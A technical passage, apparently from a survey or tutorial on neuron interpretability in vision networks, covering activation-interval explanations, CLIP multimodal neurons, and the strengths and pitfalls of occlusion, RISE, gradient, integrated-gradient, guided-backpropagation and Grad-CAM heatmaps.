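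According to Oikarinen and Weng, the feed-forward neurons in the last block of vision transformers mostly either are nearly uninterpretable or respond to one thing, with correlations above 0.9 that they never saw in convolutional networks. The explanations for ViT-B/16 are therefore short, averaging 1.8 concepts against 4.7 for ResNet-50. Some neurons still respond to an odd mix of things, such as one that responds to military ships and aircraft as well as bald eagles. About 5 percent of the neurons in this block never exceed an activation of 0.01 on any image, so they have no meaningful intervals. In the larger ViT-L/16, this was true of every neuron in the last block, and deleting that block didn't affect accuracy.

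### Logical formulas for five ranges

La Rosa and colleagues describe each part of the activation range separately. Their method, Clustered Compositional Explanations, uses the five k-means ranges from the previous section and images in which people have outlined objects, parts, colours and scenes. For each range, it searches for a logical formula of up to three concepts, such as "street AND NOT building", whose outlined regions best match the positions where the activation lies in the range. It scores the match by intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of positions in both the range and the outlined regions divided by the number in at least one of them.

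Searching all such formulas would take too long, so the method keeps only the best few at each step and extends them by one concept. It also calculates an upper limit on each candidate's IoU and skips candidates that cannot score high enough. In a test on 100 neurons, this cut the number of formulas it had to score in full from about 40,000 to 129 per neuron.

The main results come from the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. The two coverage scores in the table are the ones from the bird example.

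| Range | IoU | Explanation coverage | Samples coverage | Unspecialized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0% |

The lowest range has the best explanations by the first three scores, but its formulas are mostly unions of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few recur across neurons. To find out why, La Rosa and colleagues ran the method on untrained networks, whose weights are still random, and all five ranges received labels of this kind. They concluded that the search defaults to these labels when the activations carry no information about the annotated concepts, and called such ranges unspecialized. The last column gives the share of unspecialized ranges among 128 randomly chosen neurons.

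The high IoU in the lowest range is largely a matter of size. On average, the label there covers 54 percent of the positions in the range, and 34 percent of the labelled positions are in the range. Suppose the two had nothing to do with each other, with the label covering 54 percent of all positions and the range 34 percent. Their expected IoU would be

0.34 × 0.54 / (0.34 + 0.54 − 0.34 × 0.54) = 0.26,

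almost exactly the measured value. For an unrelated label covering 5 percent of positions and a range covering 2 percent, which is more typical of the top of the scale, it would be about 0.01. The 0.09 in the highest range is therefore much better evidence of a real match than the 0.27 in the lowest.

The control has limits. Random filters also react to colour and contrast, so an untrained convolutional network doesn't produce pure noise, and a trained neuron's lowest range might still track colour weakly. A range that matches no annotated concept could also have content that nobody annotated. But the control is easy to adapt to image samples by placing a random sample from the whole probe dataset next to the sample from the interval. If a viewer can't tell them apart, the interval probably has no content of its own.

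Ranges seem to be unspecialized because they are close to zero. La Rosa and colleagues also examined a layer of DenseNet-161 that has no ReLU, so its activations can be negative. There, the middle range, which contains the values near zero, was unspecialized in 95 percent of neurons, compared with 5 percent for both the lowest and the highest range. Strongly negative values, which ReLU sets to zero, can apparently be as specific as strongly positive ones.

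In the layers with ReLU, the labels tended to become more specific as the activation rose, which La Rosa and colleagues call progressive specialization. For example, one neuron responds to streets in increasingly specific contexts. The lower ranges also often cover the area around the object that the highest range covers.

Some of this spatial pattern may be an artefact, because the method has to enlarge the activation map to the size of the annotations, for instance by interpolation. If neighbouring positions have the values 6 and 0, interpolation fills the space between them with values such as 4.5, 3 and 1.5. Every strong response then gets a border of intermediate activations, even if the neuron reacts only to the object. One could check for this by selecting whole images whose maximum lies in the lower range, because these contain no strong response that could produce such a border.

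They also inspected the labels of 128 neurons by hand. About 85 percent were polysemantic over the full range, including one whose labels included windmill, closet and amusement park. For the highest activations alone, they cite 31 percent from an earlier inspection by Mu and Andreas (2020), whose method they extend. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the newer count treats a neuron as non-polysemantic only if the labels of all five ranges are related. If each range independently had a 31 percent chance of containing an unrelated label, 84 percent of neurons would have at least one. La Rosa and colleagues call the judgements subjective and the numbers only indicative. The estimate that about 15 percent of neurons have related labels at every level is probably more useful, because it comes from a stricter test.

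### Labelling images by hand

Automatic labels depend on a list of concepts. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) had people sort the images instead. They studied the last convolutional layer of a CLIP model and used the pre-activation to keep negative values. They divided the range between the most negative and most positive values into intervals of equal width and sampled a fixed number of images from each. They had to check millions of images to fill the outermost intervals. A person who couldn't see the activations then sorted the images into categories, so expectations about strong and weak images couldn't influence the labels. However, the categories reflected the researchers' hypothesis about the neuron.

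One neuron responds to Donald Trump. Among about 650 labelled images, more than 90 percent of those with an activation above 30 standard deviations were related to him. People associated with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, produced lower activations. Another neuron responds most strongly to words for mental illness, and responds at low to medium activation to common negative emotions such as sadness.

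The clearest change between strong and medium activations occurred in a neuron for East Africa, for which Goh and colleagues labelled more than 400 images. Flags, country names and other national symbols dominated its strongest activations, whereas ethnicity seemed to account for most of the medium ones. They suggest that every picture of a person gives weak evidence about a region, while flags are rare but give strong evidence.

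If this explanation is correct, the neuron accumulates evidence for a region throughout its range, and the kind of evidence changes with the activation. Viewers would call it a flag neuron if they saw only the flags and an ethnicity neuron if they saw only the middle of the range. A neuron that responds to different content at different activation levels therefore isn't necessarily polysemantic. Channel 136's responses to snow and dogs are harder to explain by a single function, but that possibility is worth checking before counting them as two.

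Goh and colleagues point out that their plots show a neuron's precision but not its recall. Precision is the share of images at a given activation that belong to a category, and recall is the share of the category that reaches this activation. Suppose one image in 100,000 shows a certain politician, and the neuron responds strongly to half of these images and not at all to the rest. The plot would not reveal the missed half, because vastly more images of other things also have activations near zero.

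To get around this, they also worked in the opposite direction, searching the web for photographs of various people giving a speech and recording the neuron's activations for each person. The activations were highest for Trump, and those for other people roughly followed how closely one would associate them with him.

How selective a neuron appears can depend on the measure used. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) compared several measures of selectivity, including precision, on a large set of units in AlexNet, an older convolutional network, and got different estimates.

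### Interference or information

Even if all of these observations are correct, weak activations could still be noise. In superposition, features share neurons. Suppose that feature A raises a neuron's activation by 1, while feature B, which the network represents mainly with other neurons, raises it by 0.2. The neuron's activation is then 0.2 on an image that contains only B. If this is interference that the later layers don't use, the neuron's response to B is a side effect of features sharing neurons.

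But the 0.2 could equally be a small part of how the network represents B. Goh and colleagues note that CLIP has no dedicated neuron for the vast majority of the people it recognises and represents them with combinations of neurons. On their account, the Trump neuron's weaker response to Mike Pence helps to represent Pence.

The usual argument that weak activations matter is that removing them changes the network's output. Besides the Top Impact figures, an experiment by La Rosa and colleagues supports this. They masked the activations in one range at a time and counted how often the network's prediction changed. It changed in 9.7 percent of cases for the lowest range, between 11.6 and 12.9 percent for the three middle ranges, and 13.8 percent for the highest.

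In the exponential example, the lowest k-means range contains 45 percent of the values but only 12 percent of the total activation, while the highest range contains 2 percent of the values and 9 percent of the total. Masking either range removes a similar amount of activation, so we should expect similar effects. The experiment shows that weak activations affect later layers, but it can't show that those layers make good use of them, because interference also changes predictions.

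The direction of the effect would be more informative. Useful information should improve predictions on average, whereas interference should harm them at least as often as it helps. The impact I_k has a sign, but Top Impact discards it. Averaging the signed values within each activation interval would directly test the sceptic's view, at least for effects on classification.

Other work on CLIP suggests large effects are rare. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2025) studied the part of each neuron's effect that passes through later attention layers and from there directly to the output. For each neuron, this effect was significant for fewer than 2 percent of images. They also found that a single direction in the space CLIP uses to compare images with text approximates the effect well, which suggests that each neuron has one main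 role along this path.

This result is compatible with the broad spread of Top Impact, even for a single neuron, although part of the difference must come from the models and from the path, since Top Impact includes every route to the output. The imaginary neuron with 100 large effects and 49,900 small ones has a large effect on only 0.2 percent of images, and these account for only 2 percent of its Top Impact. A count of images with significant effects leaves out the many small effects, which a sum of absolute effects includes whether or not they are meaningful.

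If the sceptic is right about superposition, sparse autoencoder features should behave differently from neurons. An autoencoder that separates A from B gives each its own feature, so a feature's lower intervals should show the same content as its top interval, only fainter, smaller or less certain. Oikarinen and Weng note that their method applies to such features without modification, so one could check this prediction with the same simulation test.

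## Heatmaps made with forward passes alone

A researcher can make two kinds of heatmap for images sampled from an activation interval using only forward passes, which are ordinary runs of the network from image to output. For the first, the researcher enlarges the neuron's activation map to the size of the image. For the second, the researcher covers parts of the image and records how far the activation falls.

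### Enlarging the activation map

Making an enlarged map takes a single forward pass per image. The researcher keeps the neuron's grid of values from that pass, enlarges it by bilinear interpolation, and overlays it on the image as colours. The interpolation gives each pixel a weighted average of the four nearest grid values.

Many researchers then reduce the colours to a mask. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, choose a threshold T for each neuron such that

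P(a > T) = 0.005,

where a stands for the neuron's value at any position of any image in the probe dataset. The mask keeps the pixels where the enlarged map is at least T. Before interpolating, they place each grid value over the centre of its receptive field, so that the map lines up with the pixels. Feucht and Bau describe a later version that keeps the top 1 percent instead of 0.5.

Suppose a neuron's position values follow the exponential distribution with mean 1, so T is ln 200, or about 5.3. In the photograph with the 4-by-4 activation map from the section on intervals, only the value 6.4 exceeds T. If the photograph has 224 by 224 pixels, neighbouring values lie 56 pixels apart, and interpolation turns the 6.4 into a blob about 50 pixels wide and 40 high. The blob's rounded outline depends only on the 6.4 and the values next to it, though it may look like the outline of an object.

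A single high threshold doesn't work for lower intervals, because any image whose maximum is below 5.3 gets an empty mask. The masks of La Rosa and colleagues, which keep only the positions between two limits, solve this problem when the interval applies to positions, but they can mislead if the researcher has selected images by their mean. The example photograph has a mean between 1 and 2, but a mask with these limits keeps only the values 1.1, 1.2 and 1.4, which make up 12 percent of the total. The map without a mask is safer for images selected by an image-level activation.

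### Where a neuron is active and what made it active

Enlarged maps are popular because they take little compute. *Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness* (Sietzen, Lechner and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that redraws them live while the user changes a 3D scene. *An Interactive Interpretability System for Breast Cancer Screening with Deep Learning* (Lu and Perer, 2022) uses masks of the top 1 percent to show radiologists "what features in the image cause a neuron to activate". That description is too strong, because the pixels responsible may lie outside the marked area.

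In a convolutional network, the pixels that affect a value have to lie within its receptive field, which is much wider than the spacing of the grid. Lu and Perer used VGG16, whose last convolutional layer has one value for every 16 by 16 pixels. Each value can depend on 196 by 196 pixels, about 150 times the area.

The pixels with a noticeable influence usually cover a smaller area than the theoretical receptive field. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) measured this area in two networks built like AlexNet by covering small parts of the input images. In the last pooling layer, the receptive field was 195 pixels across in theory but only about 70 to 72 in practice. Neighbouring values in that layer lie 32 pixels apart, so even the measured field has about five times the area of a 32-by-32-pixel grid cell. A map could therefore peak over a dog's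 cheek when the eye and ear drive the neuron.

Attention removes even this limit. For example, the map for the "Despair" feature marked the floor instead of the spilled pills. Large vision transformers tend to store information about the whole image in a few patches, mostly in uniform background. The token vectors of these patches become unusually long and hardly represent the patches' own content. According to *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026), these high-norm patches make up about 2 percent of all patches in DINOv2, a widely used transformer trained without labels.

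In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the high-norm patches in a CLIP model to a small set of neurons, which they call register neurons. Fewer than ten neurons in layer 6 had consistently high activations on those patches, and the published maps of their activations match the high-norm patches almost perfectly. To test whether these neurons cause the high norms, Jiang and colleagues copied each neuron's highest activation into a patch of their choice and set that neuron's activation to zero in all other patches. The high norm moved to the chosen patch, whatever the patch showed.

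If a register neuron's map marks a piece of blank sky, the token there may contain more about the main object than about the sky, though a viewer will probably take the neuron for a sky detector. In DINOv2, a simple classifier given only a high-norm token predicted the correct ImageNet class 84.5 percent of the time, compared with 73.3 percent for the token of a central patch.

One remedy is to train the network with registers, extra tokens that correspond to no part of the image and can store such information. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) reports that a DINOv2 model with four registers had no high-norm patches left. Registers may not fully solve the problem, however. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) argues that attention across the whole image lets a network use irrelevant background patches as a shortcut for representing the scene, and that high norms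 aren't the root cause.

A test that needs little compute can find maps that don't follow the image content. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) take two crops of an image, one shifted by a single patch horizontally and vertically. The patches in the overlap have identical pixels, but different positions in the grid and slightly different surroundings. They apply the test to sparse autoencoder features of CLIP, though it would work for neurons too. They scale each activation map to a sum of 1 and calculate the earth mover's distance, which is the least total movement, amount times distance, that turns one map into the other. A feature's score is this distance divided by the diagonal of the overlap, averaged over the feature's five top-activating images.

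With a grid of 14 by 14 patches, the overlap is 13 by 13 and its diagonal is 18.4 patches. A map concentrated on one patch that jumps five patches would score 5 / 18.4 = 0.27, while a map that stays on the same content would score 0. A high score is a good reason to distrust the map as a guide to location. A low score is weaker evidence that the map is right, because the map could stay on the same area of floor in both crops while pills elsewhere cause the activation.

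Some neurons have no map to enlarge. Output neurons, such as CaffeNet's volcano unit, and neurons in the fully connected layers before them have only one value per image. In a transformer, researchers often read a neuron at the CLS token, an extra token that collects information about the whole image and has no location. They could enlarge the same neuron's values at the patches, but those values may behave differently. Joseph and colleagues found that in deeper layers more autoencoder features were in use at the CLS token and fewer at the patches. Covering parts of the image works for all of these neurons because it requires only one value per image.

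### Covering parts of the image

Let x_R be the image x with region R replaced by a baseline, such as uniform grey. The occlusion score of the region is the fall in activation,

H(R) = f(x) − f(x_R).

To make a heatmap, the researcher slides a square patch across the image, calculates H at each location, and gives every pixel the average score of the patches that covered it. A negative score means the region suppressed the activation. Some versions lose the sign. For example, the algorithm in *Context-Aware Single-Shot Detector* (2017) adds up absolute changes, so a region that suppresses the neuron looks the same as one that excites it. *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) uses the relative fall, 1 − f(x_R)/f(x), which makes strong and weak activations easier to compare but is unstable when f(x) is close to zero.

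The score also depends on how f summarises the activation map. Suppose a patch on the example photograph reduces the peak value from 6.4 to 0 and leaves the other 15 values unchanged. If f takes the maximum, the score is only 1.8, because the next highest value is 4.6. If f takes the mean, the score is 0.4, and if f takes the value at the peak position, the score is 6.4. If the map had two equally strong peaks, covering one of them wouldn't change the maximum.

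For an image N pixels wide and high, a patch of width w and a step (stride) of s pixels, the number of covered copies is

((N − w)/s + 1)².

With N = 224, w = 64 and s = 8, this gives 21² = 441 copies, each needing a forward pass. Fifty images, ten from each of five intervals, would take 22,050 passes, plus 50 for the originals. *Salience Maps* (Bau, 2024) lists this slowness among the method's main disadvantages. However, each pass computes the activations of all neurons, so one set of copies is enough to draw a heatmap for every neuron on that image.

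Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square over photographs and recorded the activation of one neuron in layer 5, summed over its map, and the probability of the correct class. On a picture of a Pomeranian, both fell when the square hid the dog's face. On a picture of a car, the neuron's activation depended mostly on the text on the car, whereas the class probability depended mostly on the wheel. Even though this neuron was the most active in its layer on that image, its heatmap would have been a poor explanation of the classification.

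Zhou and colleagues used the same idea to measure receptive fields. For each neuron, they took the top-activating images from a set of 200,000, moved a patch of 11 by 11 random pixels across each image at a stride of 3, and recorded the change in activation at each position. This took about 5,000 occluded copies per image. The changes for each image form a discrepancy map, which is a heatmap for that neuron. To estimate the receptive field, they centred the maps on the position of the highest activation, averaged them, and measured the size of the resulting spot. The estimate may be somewhat low, because a small patch has little effect where the surrounding pixels carry the same information.

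RISE, by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, replaces the sliding patch with random masks that hide many regions at once. It works as follows:

1. Draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells and keep each cell with probability 1/2.
2. Enlarge the grid to slightly more than the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, and crop it at a random offset.
3. Multiply the image by this mask, which dims the hidden areas to zero, and record the output f.
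4. Repeat with thousands of masks and score each pixel by the average output, weighting each mask by how much of the pixel it lets through.

When masks either keep or hide each pixel, the score of pixel λ estimates E[f(x ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1], the expected output when the mask M keeps that pixel. Petsiuk and colleagues used a class probability as f, but f can also be a neuron's activation. They used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, and still found some heatmaps noisy, especially when the objects differed in size. Random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of masks, so halving it takes four times as many masks.

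A RISE score is an average activation rather than a fall in activation, so irrelevant background scores roughly the average over all masks instead of zero, and only differences between pixels are informative. RISE also works poorly for neurons that are active only when several regions are visible together. If five separate regions must be visible, about one mask in 32 activates the neuron, and the other masks contribute only zeros.

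### Patch size, fill and unfamiliar images

Patch size determines what occlusion can detect. A patch of 11 by 11 pixels covers 0.2 percent of a 224-by-224 image, which is usually too little to affect a neuron that responds to a large area of grass. A patch of 90 by 90 covers 16 percent and may hide a dog's face, its collar and the ball beside it, without showing which of them mattered. *Grad-CAM* (2016) compares six sizes from 10 to 90 pixels on a cat image and recommends 35 as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness. That recommendation is based on how the heatmap looks for one class score, and there is little reason to expect the same size to suit neurons in other layers. It is better to try at least one small and one large patch, and to treat any difference between the heatmaps as information about the neuron.

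The choice of fill matters because every fill adds content to the image. A white patch may not lower the activation of a neuron that responds to snow, and a grey square adds straight edges and corners. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) contrasts the uniform grey of Zeiler and Fergus with the random pixels of Zhou and colleagues, which avoid a flat surface but add fine texture. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that even the shape of a region can create false evidence, since a classifier may mistake an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background for a balloon. Blurring avoids sharp edges, but they found that a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred region contains from its surroundings. A region that matters could therefore get a score near zero when blurred.

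Covered images differ from the photographs the network learned from, which rarely contain floating grey squares, and training does not directly constrain how a neuron reacts to these squares. The fall in activation therefore combines the effect of losing what was under the patch with the network's reaction to the patch itself.

The second effect can spread through the network. *Making Deep Heatmaps Robust to Partial Occlusions for 3D Object Pose Estimation* (2018) compares activations with and without a striped triangle over part of an object. The triangle had more influence in deeper layers, where receptive fields are larger, even in networks trained with covered objects. In one network, it changed more than 29 percent of the activations in the last feature map.

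If grey, random and blurred fills all lower the activation by a similar amount at the same place, the cause is more likely to be the content under the patch than the patch itself. Another useful check is to put the patch on an empty part of the image. If the activation changes there too, the patch itself probably has an effect.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Even with a perfect fill, occlusion measures only the effect of removing one region while the rest of the image stays visible. At s1 = s2 = 1, both toy neurons have an activation of 1. If covering a region sets its strength to 0 and changes nothing else, the "both" neuron falls to 0 when one region is covered, so each region scores 1. The "either" neuron stays at 1 because the other region is enough by itself, so each region scores 0. Its heatmap is blank, although the two regions are entirely responsible for the activation. The scores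 also don't add up to the activation, since they sum to 2 for the "both" neuron and 0 for the "either" neuron.

| Measurement at s1 = s2 = 1 | "Both" neuron | "Either" neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Fall when covering one region | 1 | 0 |
| Fall when covering both regions | 1 | 1 |
| Activation with only one region visible | 0 | 1 |
| RISE score of each region | 0.5 | 1 |
| RISE score of the background | 0.25 | 0.75 |

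A patch large enough to cover both regions lowers each neuron's activation by 1, so the heatmap of the "either" neuron can change from blank to bright as the patch grows. The RISE scores are for masks that keep each region independently with probability 1/2. In both heatmaps, the regions score 0.25 higher than the background, so the heatmaps look identical if the colours show only this difference.

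Occlusion tests whether a region is necessary, meaning that the neuron can't keep up its activation without it. To find out whether a region is sufficient, the researcher has to do the reverse and cover everything else. For an image x from the interval z1 ≤ f(x) < z2, both questions can be put in terms of the interval:

- **Necessity:** cover R and leave the rest visible. R is necessary if the activation falls below z1.
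- **Sufficiency:** leave R visible and cover the rest. R is sufficient if the activation stays between z1 and z2.

For the toy neurons and an interval from 0.9 to 1.1, each region is necessary but not sufficient for the "both" neuron, and sufficient but not necessary for the "either" neuron. Covering part of an image can also move it out of the interval by pushing the activation above z2, which means the covered part was suppressing the neuron. These cases are worth reporting separately.

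Whether a region counts as necessary or sufficient depends on the limits of the interval. If the interval runs from 6 to 7, a drop of 0.5 takes an image from 6.4 to 5.9, which is outside the interval, so the region is necessary. The same drop from 6.9 leaves the image inside. In a wide interval, few regions are necessary and many are sufficient. The yes-or-no answer should therefore always be given with the change in activation.

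Zhou and colleagues tested which parts of an image are sufficient for a network to recognize the scene class. They divided the image into segments and repeatedly removed the one whose removal lowered the correct class's score least, until the network misclassified the image. The segments left just before the misclassification form an approximately minimal sufficient image. For bedrooms, it included the bed in 87 percent of cases. The same search works for a neuron if it stops when the activation leaves the interval. However, it finds only one sufficient set, so for the "either" neuron it would keep one of the two regions more or less arbitrarily.

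La Rosa and colleagues use a related measure, label masking, which keeps only the image regions that match a label and compares the neuron's activations on them with those on the full image. The cosine similarity, averaged over neurons, was between 0.53 and 0.68 in their five activation ranges. The measure doesn't test sufficiency as defined here, because cosine similarity ignores overall scale. A neuron whose activations all halved would still score 1, even if every one of them had left the range.

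Unfamiliar images are also a bigger problem for sufficiency tests, since these tests cover most of the picture. The tests can also mislead when the interval is low. If a completely grey image has an activation of 0.3, it already lies in the interval from 0 to 1, so a region with no effect on the neuron passes the test. Running the baseline image by itself shows whether this happens and takes one extra forward pass.

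## Heatmaps traced backward from the neuron

Occlusion tests one region at a time, so it takes hundreds of forward passes per image. Backward methods run the image through the network once, then work back from the neuron through the layers to score all the pixels together. For a single neuron, this usually takes much less compute than occlusion. The advantage disappears for a whole layer, because each neuron needs its own backward pass. A layer with 512 channels needs 512 backward passes, while the 441 forward passes in the occlusion example covered every neuron.

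### The gradient

The simplest backward heatmap is the gradient. For each pixel value x_i it gives

g_i = ∂f/∂x_i,

the rate at which the neuron's activation f changes as x_i changes. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, drew such heatmaps for class scores and noted that gradients work for neurons in any layer. For a small change d to the image,

f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + Σ g_i d_i,

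so the gradient shows which pixels would alter the activation most if they changed very slightly. It doesn't show what would happen if something larger, such as a whole ear, disappeared. Each pixel has three colour values, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute gradient of the three.

As with occlusion, the result depends on how f summarises the activation map. If f is the maximum, the backward pass starts only at the peak position. If f is the mean, it starts at all positions with equal weight. A ReLU neuron with a negative pre-activation has a gradient of zero, so its heatmap is blank. The pre-activation is therefore the better target for intervals that include zero.

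The sign of a gradient can be hard to interpret. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) give the example of a ball, where the gradient would be negative if the ball is dark on a bright background and positive if it is white on a dark one. They got clearer heatmaps for ImageNet photographs by taking absolute values, which discards the sign.

Gradient heatmaps also tend to be speckled. Smilkov and colleagues followed the gradient of one pixel while they changed an image by an amount too small to see, and it fluctuated strongly. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the image:

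(1/n) Σ g(x + noise_k).

They recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. The averaged heatmap shows the neuron's average sensitivity around the image. They judged the heatmaps by eye, on 200 images, and concede that the sharper look could have other causes, such as noise affecting some textures more than others. When an image comes from a chosen activation interval, recording the activations of its noisy copies is useful because many of them may fall outside the interval.

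At s1 = s2 = 1, the gradient of the "both" neuron is 1 for each region. The gradient of the "either" neuron is 0 for each region, because its activation stays at 1 when s1 or s2 changes slightly. Its heatmap is therefore blank, as it was when occlusion covered one region at a time.

SmoothGrad helps only near the point where the neuron saturates. Suppose noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 acts directly on the two strengths. At s1 + s2 = 1.1, about a third of the noisy copies of the "either" neuron's input fall below the saturation point, so each region scores 0.32 instead of 0. At s1 + s2 = 2, only about one in a million copies falls below it, so the heatmap stays blank.

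### Gradient times input

The gradient g_i measures how sensitive the neuron's activation is to pixel i. Multiplying it by the pixel's value x_i gives the pixel's contribution to the activation. For a linear neuron, f(x) = Σ w_i x_i, these products are exactly the terms of the sum. In a deep network with ReLUs, the activation is the sum of the products and the effect of the biases, which the heatmap doesn't show.

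For the "both" neuron at s1 = s2 = 1, each region scores 1, so the heatmap sums to 2 although the activation is 1, because the scores omit the bias of −1. The mismatch is worse at low activation. At s1 = s2 = 0.55, the scores sum to 1.1 but the activation is only 0.1. Just below s1 = s2 = 0.5, the scores are 0, so a tiny change in the image can make the whole heatmap appear or vanish. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes the same jump for a ReLU with a bias of −10. When its input rises just past 10, gradient times input gives the input a score slightly above 10 while the activation is still almost 0.

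The multiplication also copies some of the image into the heatmap. As Smilkov and colleagues point out, a black-and-white edge in the photograph can produce an edge in the heatmap even if the gradient has none. Pixels with a value of 0 always score 0, so if 0 stands for black, the heatmap can never highlight a black ball.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed a solution to saturation. Their method, integrated gradients, looks at the gradient along the whole way from a baseline image x′ to the actual image x:

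IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

In practice, the researcher blends the two images in small steps, computes the gradient at each step, averages these gradients and multiplies the average by the difference between the images. The scores satisfy

Σ IG_i = f(x) − f(x′),

a property called completeness. They therefore divide up the difference in activation between the image and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5 percent of this difference, and recommend checking it every time.

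If the baseline for the toy neurons sets both strengths to 0, the strengths rise together on the path to s1 = s2 = 1. The "both" neuron has a gradient of 0 in the first half of the path and 1 in the second, while the "either" neuron has a gradient of 1 and then 0. Each region therefore scores 0.5 in each case. Integrated gradients gives nonzero scores for the saturated neuron, where the plain gradient is 0, but its heatmaps for the two neurons are identical.

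Any method produces the same scores for both neurons if its scores are complete and it treats interchangeable regions alike. Both neurons go from 0 to 1, and the two regions play the same role in each, so each region must score 0.5. The neurons differ in when the gradient appears along the path, but averaging removes that difference. A plot of f against α would show it without extra computation. The "both" neuron stays at 0 until halfway and then rises, while the "either" neuron rises first and then stays flat.

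A different baseline can also separate the two neurons. Suppose that blurring the image halves both strengths instead of removing them. The "both" neuron has an activation of 0 on the blurred image, so the regions still score 0.5 each. The "either" neuron has an activation of 1 on both the original and the blurred image, so there is no change to divide between the regions, and each scores 0.

A heatmap is therefore hard to interpret without knowing its baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image for object recognition and advise checking that its score is near zero. A low score isn't enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of another object to score zero, and a heatmap with that picture as its baseline would reflect the other object too. With a black baseline, x_i − x′_i is 0 wherever the photograph is black, so the heatmap for a neuron that responds to dark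 pupils would omit them. The baseline's activation matters even more for images from a low interval. If the photograph has an activation of 0.4 and the baseline 0.3, the heatmap accounts for only the difference of 0.1.

Even with a fixed baseline, completeness doesn't determine how to divide the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x1, x2) at x1 = 1 and x2 = 3, with a baseline of 0. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x1, which is the smaller input all along the path from the baseline. The Shapley value gives each input 0.5, because it averages the effect of switching each input from its baseline to its actual value over all orders of switching them. They call a preference for one of these results "somewhat subjective".

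### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Two older methods change what happens to the backward signal at each ReLU. Zeiler and Fergus designed deconvolution to run a convolutional network in reverse. They keep one activation in the neuron's layer, set all others to zero, and repeat three operations until they reach the pixels. The first undoes max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small area, by putting each value back where the maximum had been. The second sets negative values to zero, and the third applies the flipped filters.

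Simonyan and colleagues showed that deconvolution is the same as computing the gradient, except at the ReLUs. There, the gradient passes the signal back if the ReLU's input was positive in the forward pass, while deconvolution passes it back if the signal itself is positive. Guided backpropagation, which *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced, requires both conditions.

| Input to the ReLU | Signal from above | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
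|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −2 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A negative signal comes from a unit that lowers the target neuron's activation. Guided backpropagation discards these signals, so it shows only what excites the neuron. Deconvolution is meant to reconstruct the pattern that caused the activation.

Zeiler and Fergus applied deconvolution to each neuron's nine strongest activations. For one neuron in layer 5, the nine image patches seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions all showed grass in the background, so the heatmaps added information to the top-activating images. *Striving for Simplicity* used a network without max pooling, and deconvolution failed to produce recognisable structure for the network's higher layers. Guided backpropagation gave sharp pictures for those layers, including for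 hidden neurons, each shown on its top ten patches. However, a sharp picture may reflect the photograph more than the neuron, and guided backpropagation has failed tests that check for this.

Another weakness shows up in the "either" neuron, which a network can compute in more than one way. Besides 1 − ReLU(1 − s1 − s2), it could use

ReLU(s1 + s2) − ReLU(s1 + s2 − 1),

which has the same value for all strengths from 0 to 1. At s1 = s2 = 1, guided backpropagation gives 0 for both regions in the first version. In the second version, the two ReLUs send back signals of 1 and −1. The true gradient adds them up to 0, but guided backpropagation drops the −1 and gives each region a score of 1. The heatmap is blank or bright depending on the wiring, even though the neuron responds identically to every image. Sundararajan and colleagues call the property that rules this out implementation invariance.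 The gradient and integrated gradients have it.

### Grad-CAM aimed at a neuron

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at an earlier layer instead of the pixels. Let A^k be the activation map of channel k in that layer, with Z positions. Following the recipe in *Saliency Maps* with the neuron's activation f in place of the class score, the researcher computes a weight for each channel,

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_p ∂f/∂A^k_p,

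and then the heatmap

L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k),

which they enlarge to the size of the image. It shows where the channels that raise the neuron on average are active. If the chosen layer is the neuron's own and f is the mean of its map, every other channel gets a weight of zero, and Grad-CAM reproduces the neuron's enlarged activation map.

Averaging the gradient over positions causes two problems for hidden neurons. First, suppose f is the neuron's value at one position and its filter covers 3 by 3 positions of the previous layer. Only nine positions of a 14-by-14 map can affect this value, but Grad-CAM applies the weight α_k at all 196, so the heatmap can highlight positions that could not have influenced the neuron. Second, positive and negative gradients cancel. If the filter has a weight of 1 on the left and −1 on the right of some channel, α_k is 0, and Grad-CAM ignores the channel even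 though the neuron depends on it.

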